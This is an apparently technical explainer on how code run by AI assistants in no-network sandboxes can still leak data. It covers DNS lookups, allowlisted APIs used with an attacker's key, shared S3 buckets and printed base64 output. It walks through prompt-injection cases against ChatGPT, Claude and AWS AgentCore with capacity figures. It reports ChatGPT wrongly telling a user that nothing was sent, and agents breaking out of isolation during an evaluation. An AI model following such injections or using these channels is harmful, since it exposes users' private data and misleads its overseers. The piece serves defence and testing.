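# What sandboxed code can leak without a network: output, files and side effects

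## What a no-network sandbox blocks and what it lets through

Chat assistants and other AI systems often answer a question by writing a short program and running it with a tool called a code interpreter. The tool runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and connections the code can reach. Operators commonly give the sandbox no network access because nobody reviews the code before it runs and the files beside it may be private. The program can still print text, return values, raise errors and write files. Software outside the sandbox, called the harness, starts the program, collects these results and passes them to the model or the user. Someone could therefore still try to use the results for exfiltration, which means moving data to a person not entitled to it.

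### One run, from request to answer

Suppose an analyst uploads two files to a chat assistant and asks for a chart of staff costs against supplier prices. One file is the company's payroll, which has 500 rows and takes up about 20 KB. That is roughly 40 bytes a row, enough for a name, a staff number and a salary. The other is a CSV file (a plain-text table) from a supplier. Somebody has hidden instructions to the model in one of its cells, and the analyst has not noticed.

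The details of what happens next vary by company, but the loop is much the same everywhere.

1. The application sends the request to the company that runs the model, and the two files go into a container, the sandbox's own small Linux system. With OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, any file in the model's input goes there automatically.
2. The model writes a program. Its first one is usually short and prints the column names and a few rows, because the model needs to know what the tables look like.
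3. The harness runs the program. In the container that Anthropic's *Code execution tool* provides for the Claude models, the program gets one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no outbound connections.
4. The harness collects the results. Anthropic's returns the printed output, any error messages and a return code, which is zero for success and some other number for failure. It also gives each command an empty output directory and captures whatever files the command leaves at the top level. Files anywhere else stay in the container.
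5. The printed text enters the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next words. If the program failed, the model can rewrite it and try again, up to five times according to Google's *Code execution*, the guide to the same feature in Gemini. Google bills the generated code and its result as input to the model, alongside the original prompt.
6. The model writes its answer and the application displays it with the chart. The chart itself may take a separate path: Anthropic's model never receives the list of captured files, and the application downloads them by ID. OpenAI's model cites the file in its next message, and the application can turn the citation into a download link.

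The middle steps can repeat many times. In *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Claude to recreate a chart from a spreadsheet and a screenshot, which took five follow-up requests. An ordinary session therefore gives sandboxed code many chances to send something out.

### What the missing network stops

Without a connection, code in the sandbox cannot post the payroll to a server or fetch more hostile code from one. When Anthropic added a code interpreter with limited internet access to its Claude app in September 2025, it warned on its help page that an attacker's instructions could trick Claude into downloading and running untrusted code, or into reading private data and sending it out of the sandbox. Willison, who reported the warning, pointed out that ChatGPT's version had no internet access at all at the time, which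 limited the damage an attacker's instructions could do.

A sandbox described as having "no network" often still has some network access. Willison (2026) found in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that by January 2026 ChatGPT's container still could not make outbound requests, but it could install public software packages through a proxy that OpenAI runs, and a separate tool could download files into it. Name lookups, which translate a web address into a number, are another connection that operators can overlook.

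A code interpreter exists to return results, so every practical design has to leave open some output channel, an intended route by which results leave the sandbox. If an operator blocked all output as well as the network, the analyst would get no chart. The model would get no sign that its program had crashed, so even a typo would end the job.

### Who might want the data out

The user may be the attacker. Suppose a company leaves a confidential price list in the sandbox of its public customer-service assistant. A customer can ask the assistant to run a program that prints the list. This attack is easy because the output appears on the customer's own screen. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "direct prompting attack" for cases where the attacker is the system's primary user.

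An outsider can attack through the supplier's file by prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as instructions. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software-security group OWASP's list of risks, calls the injection indirect when the text comes from an outside source such as a website or file, as it does in the analyst's case. The attack works because generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", as NIST puts it, so the analyst's request and the sentence in the supplier's cell both reach the model as text. NIST adds that the primary user is in many cases the victim. But the outsider has a harder job than the hostile customer, because the output goes back to the analyst and the supplier sees none of it unless something carries it further.

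A malicious package can do harm without persuading anyone. Programs import other people's libraries, and a hostile library has the same access to the payroll file as the chart code that imports it. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents' code on Linux, assumes that attackers may influence package scripts as well as downloaded files, tool outputs and generated commands. Anthropic reduces the risk from packages by offering only preinstalled libraries, while ChatGPT's proxy increases it.

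The model itself might also write code that leaks data, without anyone encouraging it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that checks an agent's actions, assumes the agent may be fully adversarial, meaning it may attempt any operation on any channel and try to mislead the monitor about the purpose. This is a worst-case design assumption, not evidence that models in use behave this way. It is still useful, because a monitor that works against such an agent does not need to determine whether an injection, a bad package or the model caused a given action.

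A leak needs data that the code can read, a channel, and a recipient who is not entitled to the data. Printing 500 salaries on the analyst's screen is a leak if the supplier reads them, but not if only the analyst does, because she uploaded them. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the leak. If the analyst handles the supplier's prices in one session and the payroll in another, with nothing shared between them, code that follows the instructions in the CSV file cannot read the payroll.

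### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on private data. Access controls can stop the service from reading data the customer hasn't given it, but they can't stop it from passing the data it was given to the service's owner. Lampson defined the "confinement problem" as the task of running a program so that it cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller. He also noted that customers should worry more about leaks than about bad work, because wrong answers give the customer evidence of the fault, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

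Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a confined program can leak data. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an unconfined one can read, at once or later. An obvious example is a file in the owner's directory. File locks are a less obvious one. If a system refuses to open a file that another program has open, one program can send a bit by holding the file open or leaving it closed, and a second can read the bit by trying to open it. Lampson showed that three such files, one for the data and two to keep sender and receiver in step, are enough to transmit a stream of bits.

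Legitimate channels are meant to carry something to an outsider, but they can carry more than they should. Lampson's example is a service's bill, which can encode the customer's data in the amount because the service's owner must receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and Lampson thought that cutting it to zero would take far more drastic measures. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a service can alternate between computing and reading from disk, and another program on the same machine can detect the effect on its own speed. Such a channel may be very slow, but suitable encoding makes it reliable unless the effect is exactly zero.

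Printed text and returned files don't fit neatly into this 1973 scheme, under which they would have been the answer to the caller and therefore not a leak. Vitaly Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, define legitimate channels more broadly as "declared outputs", which include a code interpreter's text and files.

Lampson then looked for rules that would close the channels. He began by requiring a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise, it could collect data during one call and hand it over when its owner calls. Code interpreters relax this condition for convenience. Anthropic starts a new container for each request by default, but an application can ask to reuse an earlier one, whose files remain available for up to 30 days. OpenAI discards a container's contents after 20 minutes without use. If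 one program left a copy of the payroll in a scratch directory, the next program to run in that container could read it.

The simplest way to confine a memoryless program is total isolation, which means the program makes no calls to any other program. This is sufficient, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". Even asking the operating system to open a file is a call, and the file-lock trick shows that such a call can leak information.

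Lampson instead proposed a transitivity rule, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and its builders have to find and close every channel it offers. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. The customer calculates the bill from published terms before the job starts, as with a purchase order, and the service can refuse. For running time, the operating system has to enforce the caller's choice by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk traffic. A harness could do something similar for the payroll run by always reporting back after exactly 30 seconds.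 Enforcement may use a lot of computing resources, and Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit it, which is why later work measures these channels in bits.

### When the caller is a language model

All these rules still let the caller receive the data. That was reasonable when the caller was acting for the customer and had no reason to give the customer's data away. In a code interpreter, the caller is the model. It may follow instructions in the text it gets back, and it often has tools that reach other people, such as web search or email.

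In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a system that an attacker can coerce into using its powers for the attacker's benefit. According to the agency, a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's conclusion that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database query) can be. The magazine also reports that detection and training are "doomed to failure", which is stronger than the agency's own description of mitigation as a vibrant area of research. It seems safer to take the milder reading, that such measures may make successful injections rarer but nobody should rely on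 them to rule injection out.

In the payroll run, the leak could start when the model prints the first rows of the supplier's file to learn its columns, which brings the hidden instructions into its context. If the model follows them, its next program draws the chart and also prints the payroll, and the harness returns the output as usual. The rows are now in the model's context, on the servers of the company that runs the model. *Kairos* assumes that this company does not collude with the attacker, as most designs must if they use a commercial model. The model then puts the rows into a web request or an email, so they get out without the sandbox opening a connection.

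Lampson's transitivity rule arguably covers this, because he defined a call as any transfer of control that the confined program causes, and printed text that steers the model looks like one. Since nobody can fully trust the model, the rule would confine it too, and it would lose web search and email before it read the payroll. That would work, but many users would refuse to give up those tools. *Sandlock* attributes the difficulty to the "lethal trifecta", a single context that combines private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. Confining one sandbox cannot break the combination, because a legitimate step often needs all three. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, similarly acknowledges that confinement limits the damage a hijacked model can do but does not prevent the hijack. Information-flow control labels data and enforces rules on where it may go, in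 an attempt to withhold only the tools that would carry private data away.

In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, code in the sandbox can call other tools that the application supplies, without the model having to relay anything. The container still has no internet access, but if one of those tools sends email, a line in the chart program may be able to call it directly. It therefore matters a great deal which tools the developer exposes to sandboxed code.

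For the payroll run, the channels and their recipients are these:

| Channel | First recipient | Who may receive the data next |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text and error messages | The model, on its provider's servers | The analyst; anyone the model's other tools can contact |
| Return code | The model | Anyone who sees how the model reacts |
| Generated files, such as the chart | The application, then the analyst | Colleagues, and programs that open the file later |
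| Files left in the container | The next program to run there | Whoever receives that program's output |
| Tool calls from inside the sandbox | The tool | Anyone the tool contacts |
| Package proxies, name lookups and other remaining connections | The operator's proxy or name server | Possibly a server under the attacker's control |
| Running time, system load and file sizes | The harness and other programs on the machine | Anyone able to observe them |

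## Connections that remain when the network is switched off

A "no network" setting has often blocked only ordinary web traffic and left open other connections that the product needs, such as those used to look up a storage service by name. These connections are dangerous because data can leave through them without passing through the model. In the payroll run, hostile code could send the salaries straight from the sandbox to the supplier without any row appearing in the printed output or the model's answer.

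### How a name lookup carries data

A web request normally starts with a name lookup through the Domain Name System (DNS). The program sends the name to a resolver, a server that the network's operator usually provides. If the resolver has no stored answer, it passes the query along until the query reaches the authoritative server, which holds the domain's official records. The domain's owner chooses that server and can run it personally.

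If the supplier owns example.com, code in the sandbox can leak Jones's salary by looking up "jones-48200.example.com". Although no machine has that name, the resolver has no record of whether it exists, so it forwards the full name to the supplier's server. The supplier can then read the salary in the server's log, even though the sandbox has contacted only its own resolver.

DNS replies can carry data too. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a two-way link in which the code puts fragments of data into the names it looks up, and the attacker's server puts fragments of commands into its answers. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) documents a version in which each IP address in a reply holds up to three characters of a command. This is slow, but it lets an attacker explore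 the sandbox and decide what to take.

Blocking web traffic doesn't prevent a leak if the DNS lookup happens before the block. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* reports that the proxy that filters Claude's web traffic correctly refused a request to an outside server, but the lookup had already delivered the data.

Each lookup carries little data. A full name can have at most 253 characters, with at most 63 between one dot and the next. The attacker's own domain, the dots and a sequence number use some of these, which leaves about 200 for data. DNS treats capital and small letters as the same, so a safe encoding has only 32 symbols, each carrying five bits. A lookup can therefore carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is about three rows of the payroll, and the whole 20 KB file needs about 160 lookups. BeyondTrust's format puts up to 60 characters of data in each name. These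 carry 45 bytes, so the file would need about 445 lookups, which take 45 seconds at ten a second.

An attacker may not need the whole file. Check Point Research points out that an attacker can use a malicious prompt to tell the model to send its conclusions instead of the source documents. For example, the names and salaries of the three best-paid employees would fit into one lookup.

### Lookups from ChatGPT

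Check Point Research found that ChatGPT's code interpreter blocked direct connections but still resolved external domain names. A single malicious prompt was enough to leak data this way, and people routinely copy prompts from websites that promise better results. The researchers built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share, to act as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment.

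ChatGPT normally shows an approval request before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service. Here it showed none, and when the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to the researchers, the model assumed its sandbox could not send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer. If they are right, a false description of the sandbox is itself a weakness, because it removes a check that might have caught the leak.

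OpenAI told the researchers that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The leak could therefore still have worked in January, when Willison found that the container could not make outbound requests.

### Lookups from AWS AgentCore

AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running AI agents. Its code interpreter has a "sandbox mode", which AWS originally advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust, a security company, told AWS on 1 September 2025 that code in this mode could look up any public domain name. AWS reproduced the result within three days. It deployed a fix on 1 November, but told BeyondTrust on 17 November that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors". On 23 December it decided to change the documentation rather than the behaviour, because it considered the lookups intended.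 BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April.

AWS had a reason to allow DNS lookups. Sandbox mode gives code access to S3, Amazon's storage service, and programs find S3 by name. But only S3's own names need to resolve for that. According to Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, after the fix those names still resolve but google.com does not. AWS could apparently have kept storage working all along without letting code look up every other domain.

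Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same gap in a different way and reported it on 17 November 2025. The team started with the metadata service, a server that gives each virtual machine information about itself, and found a web address there for uploading logs to S3. A machine that uploads to S3 must be able to look up S3's name, so the team tried looking up an outside name and then a domain of its own, whose server received the query at once.

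Any code in the sandbox can also request temporary credentials from the metadata service. These are for the interpreter's role, the set of permissions that decides which of the customer's AWS resources the code can use. Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in a tool meant to run code, but it is serious in combination with DNS, because an attacker can send the credentials out and use them elsewhere. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account. A leak could therefore expose far more than the files a user had uploaded.

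In response to Unit 42, AWS began requiring programs in new agents to obtain a session token before reading anything from the metadata service, starting on 14 February 2026. This helps against an attacker who can only trick an agent into fetching a web address, but does little against code already running in the sandbox, which can also request a token.

After the April fix, Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same tests in each of the interpreter's network modes. One of them, VPC mode, connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls, and AWS had recommended it to anyone who needed complete isolation. These are his results from 26 April 2026, in AWS's Frankfurt region:

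| Mode | Do outside names resolve? | What can the code connect to? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Anything |
| Sandbox | No | S3 only |
| VPC without a DNS firewall | Yes | The customer's private endpoints |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | No | The customer's private endpoints |

Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, yet google.com still resolved, because a private network on AWS uses Amazon's resolver by default and that resolver forwards queries for any name. A customer who followed the advice to move to VPC mode but skipped the DNS firewall would have reopened the leak. Gebala showed that this path was open but did not set up a hostile name server to receive data through it. His suggestion that Unit 42 may actually have tested public mode is unlikely to be right, since AWS itself had reproduced BeyondTrust's identical finding in sandbox mode.

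The AgentCore flaw very probably has no CVE number, the identifier that a public catalogue gives to a software vulnerability, though sources disagree. In a forum post, *Interactive Shells in AI Sandboxes*, NetGuard_Mike (2026) calls it CVE-2026-0894. The Hacker News reports that it has no CVE identifier, and Gebala agrees, explaining that AWS classed the lookups as documented behaviour. BeyondTrust's own account lists a report number and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but no CVE. The confusion may come from AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), which came out on the same day as BeyondTrust's report but concerns a different problem, in the AgentCore starter toolkit. A company that tracks vulnerabilities by CVE number would probably have received no alert about the lookups.

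### Lookups from Claude

On 28 November 2025, Zenity Labs, another security company, reported the same kind of leak in Claude. Its researcher put a document in Google Drive that looked like a company policy on using AI. It contained instructions for Claude to run a "mandatory" test of its own sandbox. When the user asked for a summary, Claude saved an earlier chat message to a file and tried to send it out, and the message left the sandbox in a lookup.

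The chat and the sandbox are separate environments, so code in the sandbox could not have read the message unless the model copied it there. An operator who counts only the files a user uploads will therefore underestimate what a leak can expose, because the model may be able to copy anything in its context into the sandbox.

Anthropic confirmed the vulnerability on 4 December, and a retest on 12 December showed that the channel was closed. By 29 May 2026 it was open again because a newer deployment had brought the fault back. Anthropic already knew about this from another researcher's report.

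On the second visit, the Zenity researcher uploaded a pickle, a file of stored Python objects that can run code when a program loads it. Claude wrote a script to inspect the file and loaded it without checking it first, which gave the attacker a two-way link over DNS. Claude could not reply while the link was running, so an attentive user might have noticed something. Anthropic closed this report as a duplicate, arguing that blocking the outgoing DNS lookup also blocks the answer. This argument is sound because the attacker's server can only send commands in reply to a query. Zenity Labs' timeline ends that day, when Anthropic was tracking the fault but there was no date for a second fix.

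Vendors can avoid this gap, and in the sandbox behind Google's Gemini lookups failed too.

### Allowed services that anyone can join

The Claude app's code interpreter has limited network access by design. In October 2025, its default setting let code reach the hosts on a short allowlist, described as "package managers only", so that it could install software. The first entry on the list was Anthropic's API, which developers' programs use to access Claude.

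The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that anyone can open an account on that API. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he describes a document with hidden instructions that made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file. Claude then ran code that uploaded the file through the Files API, which stores files for later use. The code used a key supplied by the attacker, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

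This route can carry far more data than DNS. The Files API accepts files of up to 30 MB, enough for 1,500 copies of the payroll. Sending that much over DNS would take about 240,000 lookups. Claude often refused the instructions, especially when it could see the key, but Rehberger eventually found a version that it would follow.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the ticket within an hour as out of scope, calling the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger objected that it was a security vulnerability because the default network settings were at fault. On 30 October Anthropic agreed that such reports were in scope and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process.

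The same route worked in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office tasks. Cowork's virtual machine also blocked most network destinations but not the Anthropic API. Two days after Anthropic released a preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack on a user who had connected a folder of confidential property documents. The user also uploaded a Word file that was presented as a skill for Claude but contained instructions in white one-point type. Claude then uploaded a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, and nobody had to approve the upload.

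That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Using a different malicious document, PromptArmor also succeeded against Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections. A stronger model may make the attack harder, but relying on that is unwise while the route stays open. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without fixing it, and neither account records a later fix.

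In both cases, Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious behaviour. Willison, whom PromptArmor quotes, thought this unfair to people who are not programmers. Users would probably also struggle to spot an upload to a legitimate Anthropic address, since the only sign of trouble is whose key the code used.

### Shared storage, packages and local services

Cloud storage has the same weakness as the Files API. After AWS stopped outside lookups from AgentCore's sandbox mode, Sonrai Security tested which S3 buckets (named storage areas, each belonging to one customer) the code could still use. The code could read and write buckets belonging to other organisations. Sonrai built a two-way link in which the attacker leaves commands in a bucket and the sandboxed code writes its results back. In Lampson's terms, the bucket is a storage channel. It can carry a lot of data, since AWS's *Execute code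 and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* gives a limit of 5 GB for a file that code uploads to S3.

Gebala had considered a similar theft, without trying it, and thought that narrowing the interpreter's role would prevent it. Sonrai's tests suggest that this is not enough. The interpreter could use a public bucket without any role, and a private one through a pre-signed address, which is a web address with the permission built in. An attacker can put such addresses in the hostile code.

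Sonrai does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS intends sandbox mode to reach S3 and cannot know which buckets a customer needs. AWS's *Resource management* documentation page now accurately describes the mode as having "limited external network access", so customers who read it at least know that some access remains to be restricted.

Leaks through packages are less well documented. Rehberger thought that other entries on Claude's allowlist might allow attacks like his, but he did not demonstrate one. His suspicion is reasonable because the approved services included GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files, and the npm and PyPI registries, where anyone can publish a package. If the sandbox lets code upload as well as download, and the attacker supplies the login, these sites could carry data out as the Files API did. A mirror, which is a local copy of a registry,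 is safer if it only serves packages that the operator has already copied. If it forwards requests for unknown packages, the requested names can carry data much as DNS names do, although the attacker would need some way to read the forwarded requests.

Package installers can also let hostile commands in. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes a function in AgentCore's developer kit that did not properly check package names, so a crafted name could get past its filter. A month later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) reported another flaw in the same function that could let a logged-in remote user run commands in the sandbox. Versions 1.18.1 and later do not have this second flaw.

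Sandboxed code may also be able to reach local services despite a network block, such as AgentCore's metadata service and the tools that an application exposes to the code. A tool with a local address can still have full internet access.

### Closing the routes and testing them again

The leaks above were all demonstrations by researchers. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, according to an August report by the evaluation organisation METR.

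The simplest control for DNS is to give the sandbox no resolver. Code that draws a chart from two local files doesn't need one. If the code has to reach a few known servers, the operator can provide a resolver that returns stored addresses for those names and an error for everything else. This resolver must never forward a query, because forwarding carries the data out. Limiting the number of lookups is a much weaker control, because ten lookups at 125 bytes each would still carry 31 rows of the payroll.

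A DNS firewall with an allowlist comes close to fixed answers. After Gebala added one that permitted only Amazon's names to a private network, the same code could no longer resolve google.com. AWS's *Network architecture* warns that such a firewall does not stop code from connecting directly to a numeric address, since no lookup takes place, so the operator has to block those connections separately.

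For services that anyone can join, controls must restrict which account the code can use as well as which destination it can reach. Rehberger proposed that Claude's sandbox should only be able to communicate with the logged-in user's own account. One way is to keep credentials out of the sandbox and have a proxy remove any key the code supplies, then attach the user's key to each request. The payroll would then land in the analyst's account, where the supplier cannot see it. For S3, Sonrai recommends VPC mode with an endpoint policy, a rule on the connection to S3 that lists the permitted buckets. Requests to any other bucket then fail, whatever permission the code brings.

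None of these controls is permanent. AWS withdrew its first fix for AgentCore within 16 days, and a new deployment undid Anthropic's fix for Claude within six months. Operators should therefore repeat their isolation tests after every deployment, including those that seem unrelated to the network.

The test has to be observed from outside the sandbox. When BeyondTrust first tried to contact its own server from AgentCore, the command appeared to fail, and the only evidence that the lookup had arrived was in the server's log. A tester who relied on the error message would have concluded that the sandbox was isolated. A thorough test would look up a fresh name under a domain that the tester owns, connect to a numeric address, and try to use another account's key to upload a harmless file to every allowed service and storage system. Testing need not be expensive; Gebala's tests took him six hours,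 and AWS charged him eight cents.

Checking the settings is easier but proves less. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* rule automatically flags custom interpreters in public or sandbox mode. It checks only the mode, so it would accept a VPC interpreter that has no DNS firewall and still resolves outside names. Gebala also found that the list returned by AWS's API omits the built-in interpreter, so a script that works through that list will never test it.

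## Printed output and return values

From here on, we assume that the network is fully off, so the sandbox has no resolver, package proxy or route to shared storage. Hostile code can still put data in the results that the harness collects. Printed text is the easiest place to put it, because it can carry anything the code can read and the harness routinely delivers it.

### How results reach the reader

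A Linux program can write text to two standard streams, one for ordinary output and one for errors. The harness reads and saves both. When the program ends, the harness also receives its return code, often called the exit code.

A return value is the result of a function or a line of code, and it exists only in the program's memory until something converts it to text. Many interpreters automatically convert the value of a program's last line to text and display it. If that line contains only the name of a variable holding the payroll, the interpreter displays the payroll, even though the code has no print instruction.

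Error messages can leak as much data as ordinary output. Python often quotes the value that caused an error, so trying to convert "Jones" to a number puts the name in the error text. Hostile code can also raise an error on purpose and use the whole payroll as its message. Data can therefore still leak if an operator discards ordinary output but keeps errors for debugging.

Sandboxed code can also leak data through charts, which Google returns as images inside the response. An image can show a table of salaries as easily as a bar chart, and many current models can read it.

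In most of these products the vendor runs the harness, but sometimes the developer does. With Anthropic's *Bash tool*, Claude only requests a command, and the developer's application runs it and returns the output. The developer decides what to return and how much. The application also keeps one session open between commands, so files and settings from earlier commands remain available.

The model may receive output before the program has finished. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's hosted shell, a tool that lets a model run commands in a container, the harness relays text to the model in near real time. If the harness then stops the program for taking too long, the output already printed remains in the model's context. For developers who run the tool on their own machines, OpenAI's *Shell* recommends returning partial output after a timeout.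 This helps the model work out what went wrong, but it also means that a time limit cannot reliably keep data inside the sandbox.

Developers may not see everything the model has read. In *BUG*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that the API's response left out the code interpreter's printed text unless they requested it with a special option. A developer who didn't know about the option would have no copy of the output to check after a suspected leak.

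### Limits on size

Vendors limit output mainly to save space in the model's context. According to Xu and colleagues, a command that processes data can produce a lot of text that uses up the context without helping the model. In their design, the model chooses a cap for each command, and the harness enforces it by keeping the beginning and end of the output and marking what it omits. This saves space well but is weak protection against leaks, because instructions that have taken control of the model can make it choose a higher cap.

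OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, also accepts a requested cap but reduces any cap above the server's maximum. This is safer because neither the model nor the sandboxed code can raise that maximum.

Published figures are patchy. Microsoft's sample for the same shell tool on its Azure cloud shows a cap of 4,096. AWS's *OutputFile* gives a limit for files from the code interpreter in Bedrock Agents, another of its services for building agents. The figures below for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, come from *Execution Environment*, a set of unofficial notes.

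| Tool | What it returns | Limit on results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code execution tool | Printed text, errors, return code, file IDs | Oversized output causes an error; no published figure |
| OpenAI's code interpreter | Printed text on request, links to files | None stated |
| OpenAI's hosted shell | Printed text, errors, exit outcome, files | Set by the model for each command, for example 1,000 characters |
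| Shell tool on Microsoft Azure | Printed text, errors, exit code | 4,096 in the sample |
| Google's Gemini API | Text, charts as images | None stated, but a run can last only 30 seconds |
| OpenRouter's shell | Printed text, errors, exit code or timeout | A server maximum that may change |
| AWS Bedrock Agents | Files | 1,000,000 bytes a file |
| Claude Code, according to *Execution Environment* | Command output | 30,000 characters by default, 150,000 at most |

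A limit on text does not cover files. One file of the size that AWS allows could hold dozens of copies of the payroll.

### The Gemini sandbox case

The best-documented case of a large leak through printed text comes from a preview of Google's Gemini, which Google invited security researchers to attack at an event in Las Vegas in 2024. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes what Carta and Justin Gardner found there. The preview had a button that ran Python code written by Gemini. Users could replace that code with their own before running it, so the researchers did not need prompt injection.

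They didn't try to break out of the sandbox, although Google offered up to $100,000 for an escape. The sandbox ran on gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and handles them in a restricted layer. Carta knew of nobody who had escaped it. A member of Google's security team suggested looking for data inside the sandbox that users weren't supposed to see.

The sandbox offered only a custom version of Python, with no command line. But that version included the standard module for working with files, so the researchers wrote a short script that listed files with their sizes and permissions. The script found a 579 MB program file.

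The researchers then tried to send the file out over TCP (the basic protocol for internet connections), over the web and through DNS lookups, but every attempt failed. Printing the whole file at once made the sandbox hang until it timed out. Finally, they read the file about 10 MB at a time and printed each piece in base64, which writes every three bytes as four ordinary characters so that a program file can pass through a text display undamaged. They automated the requests with a web-testing tool and joined the pieces on their own computer. Carta says it took several hours to get to that point.

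A 10 MB piece becomes more than 13 million characters in base64, far too many for most models to read, so the results probably reached the researchers' browser without passing through Gemini. A tool that sends all its output to a model would have made the job much harder.

The file contained directories of Python source code from Google's internal repository, including the code that the sandbox used to request information from services such as Google Flights. Google's security team had approved the source code for public exposure well before launch, so the leak was less serious than it looked. Google had also left a marker in one of the source files for detecting attempts to copy the script. A filter searching for the marker as plain text would probably have missed it, because base64 encoding changes the text.

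The researchers kept searching the file and found that it also contained definitions of the messages that Google's internal programs exchange, which Google had not meant to expose. One listed the categories that Google uses to classify user data, and others concerned credentials and permissions. The definitions contained no user data, but according to Carta, Google treats them as highly confidential. The build process automatically adds security definitions to any program that seems to need them. This program did not need them, and the security team had not caught the addition in its review.

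The researchers reported the definitions to Google and won the event's top award. Carta gives no date for a fix. The case concerns a 2024 preview, so the contents of today's Gemini sandbox may be different.

Despite the failed connections, code could contact some Google services through a local link to the harness when Gemini itself started the sandbox to carry out a plan. With help from Google's team, the researchers tried to get their code into this more privileged sandbox by injecting instructions while Gemini was planning, and they occasionally appeared to succeed. They had hoped to use a function that might read files on Google's internal systems, but Google found that code in the sandbox could not call it.

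Anyone who reads a sandbox's output can read whatever the code inside can read. In the Gemini case, the isolation worked well, but the researchers still obtained a complete copy of the program file.

### Which data a size cap protects

Base64 makes a file a third larger, so the 579 MB file becomes about 772 million characters, which the researchers could print in about 58 pieces. The table compares a hypothetical Google limit of 30,000 characters per run, the default reported for Claude Code, with the 1,000 characters in OpenAI's example.

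| Data | Characters to print | Runs at 30,000 characters | Runs at 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini program file, in base64 | 772 million | About 25,700 | About 772,000 |
| Payroll, in base64 | 26,700 | 1 | 27 |
| Payroll, as plain text | 20,000 | 1 | 20 |
| An access key of 100 characters | 100 | 1 | 1 |

A cap of 30,000 characters would have slowed the researchers down considerably, but it would not protect the payroll. Even under the lower cap, hostile code could print the payroll 25 rows at a time, and twenty runs in one session would not necessarily look suspicious.

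Repeated requests may be enough to get the large file out too. OpenAI allows each organisation 100 code interpreter requests a minute. If each request printed 30,000 characters, the whole program file would take a little over four hours. Cost is a more serious obstacle when the output passes through a model. Google bills text in units called tokens and equates a million of them with roughly 2 MB, so the file would come to about 386 million tokens. It charges for results as both input and output. The payroll would use only about 10,000 tokens as plain text.

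A cap on each command's output is also less effective if the model can send many commands together. OpenRouter accepts up to 100 in one call. If each could return 1,000 characters, one call could return 100,000, enough for five copies of the payroll. An operator who wants to limit leaks with a cap should therefore apply it to all the output in a session, including error messages. A session cap of one million characters would let out only about 0.13% of the Gemini file.

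But an attacker may want only that 0.13%. The valuable definitions were a small part of the Gemini file, and Carta found some of them by searching its text for "Dogfood", Google's term for testing products internally before release. The researchers did this on their own computer after copying everything out, but a program in the sandbox could have run the same search and printed only the matching parts. They would have needed to guess the search terms, which is easier with several attempts.

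A cap on output size protects data that is useful only in bulk, such as a video archive or the many gigabytes of numbers that make up a large language model. It doesn't protect passwords, access keys, medical results or the salaries of a 500-person company. The operator has to protect those by controlling who receives the output or what the code can read.

### When printing is a leak

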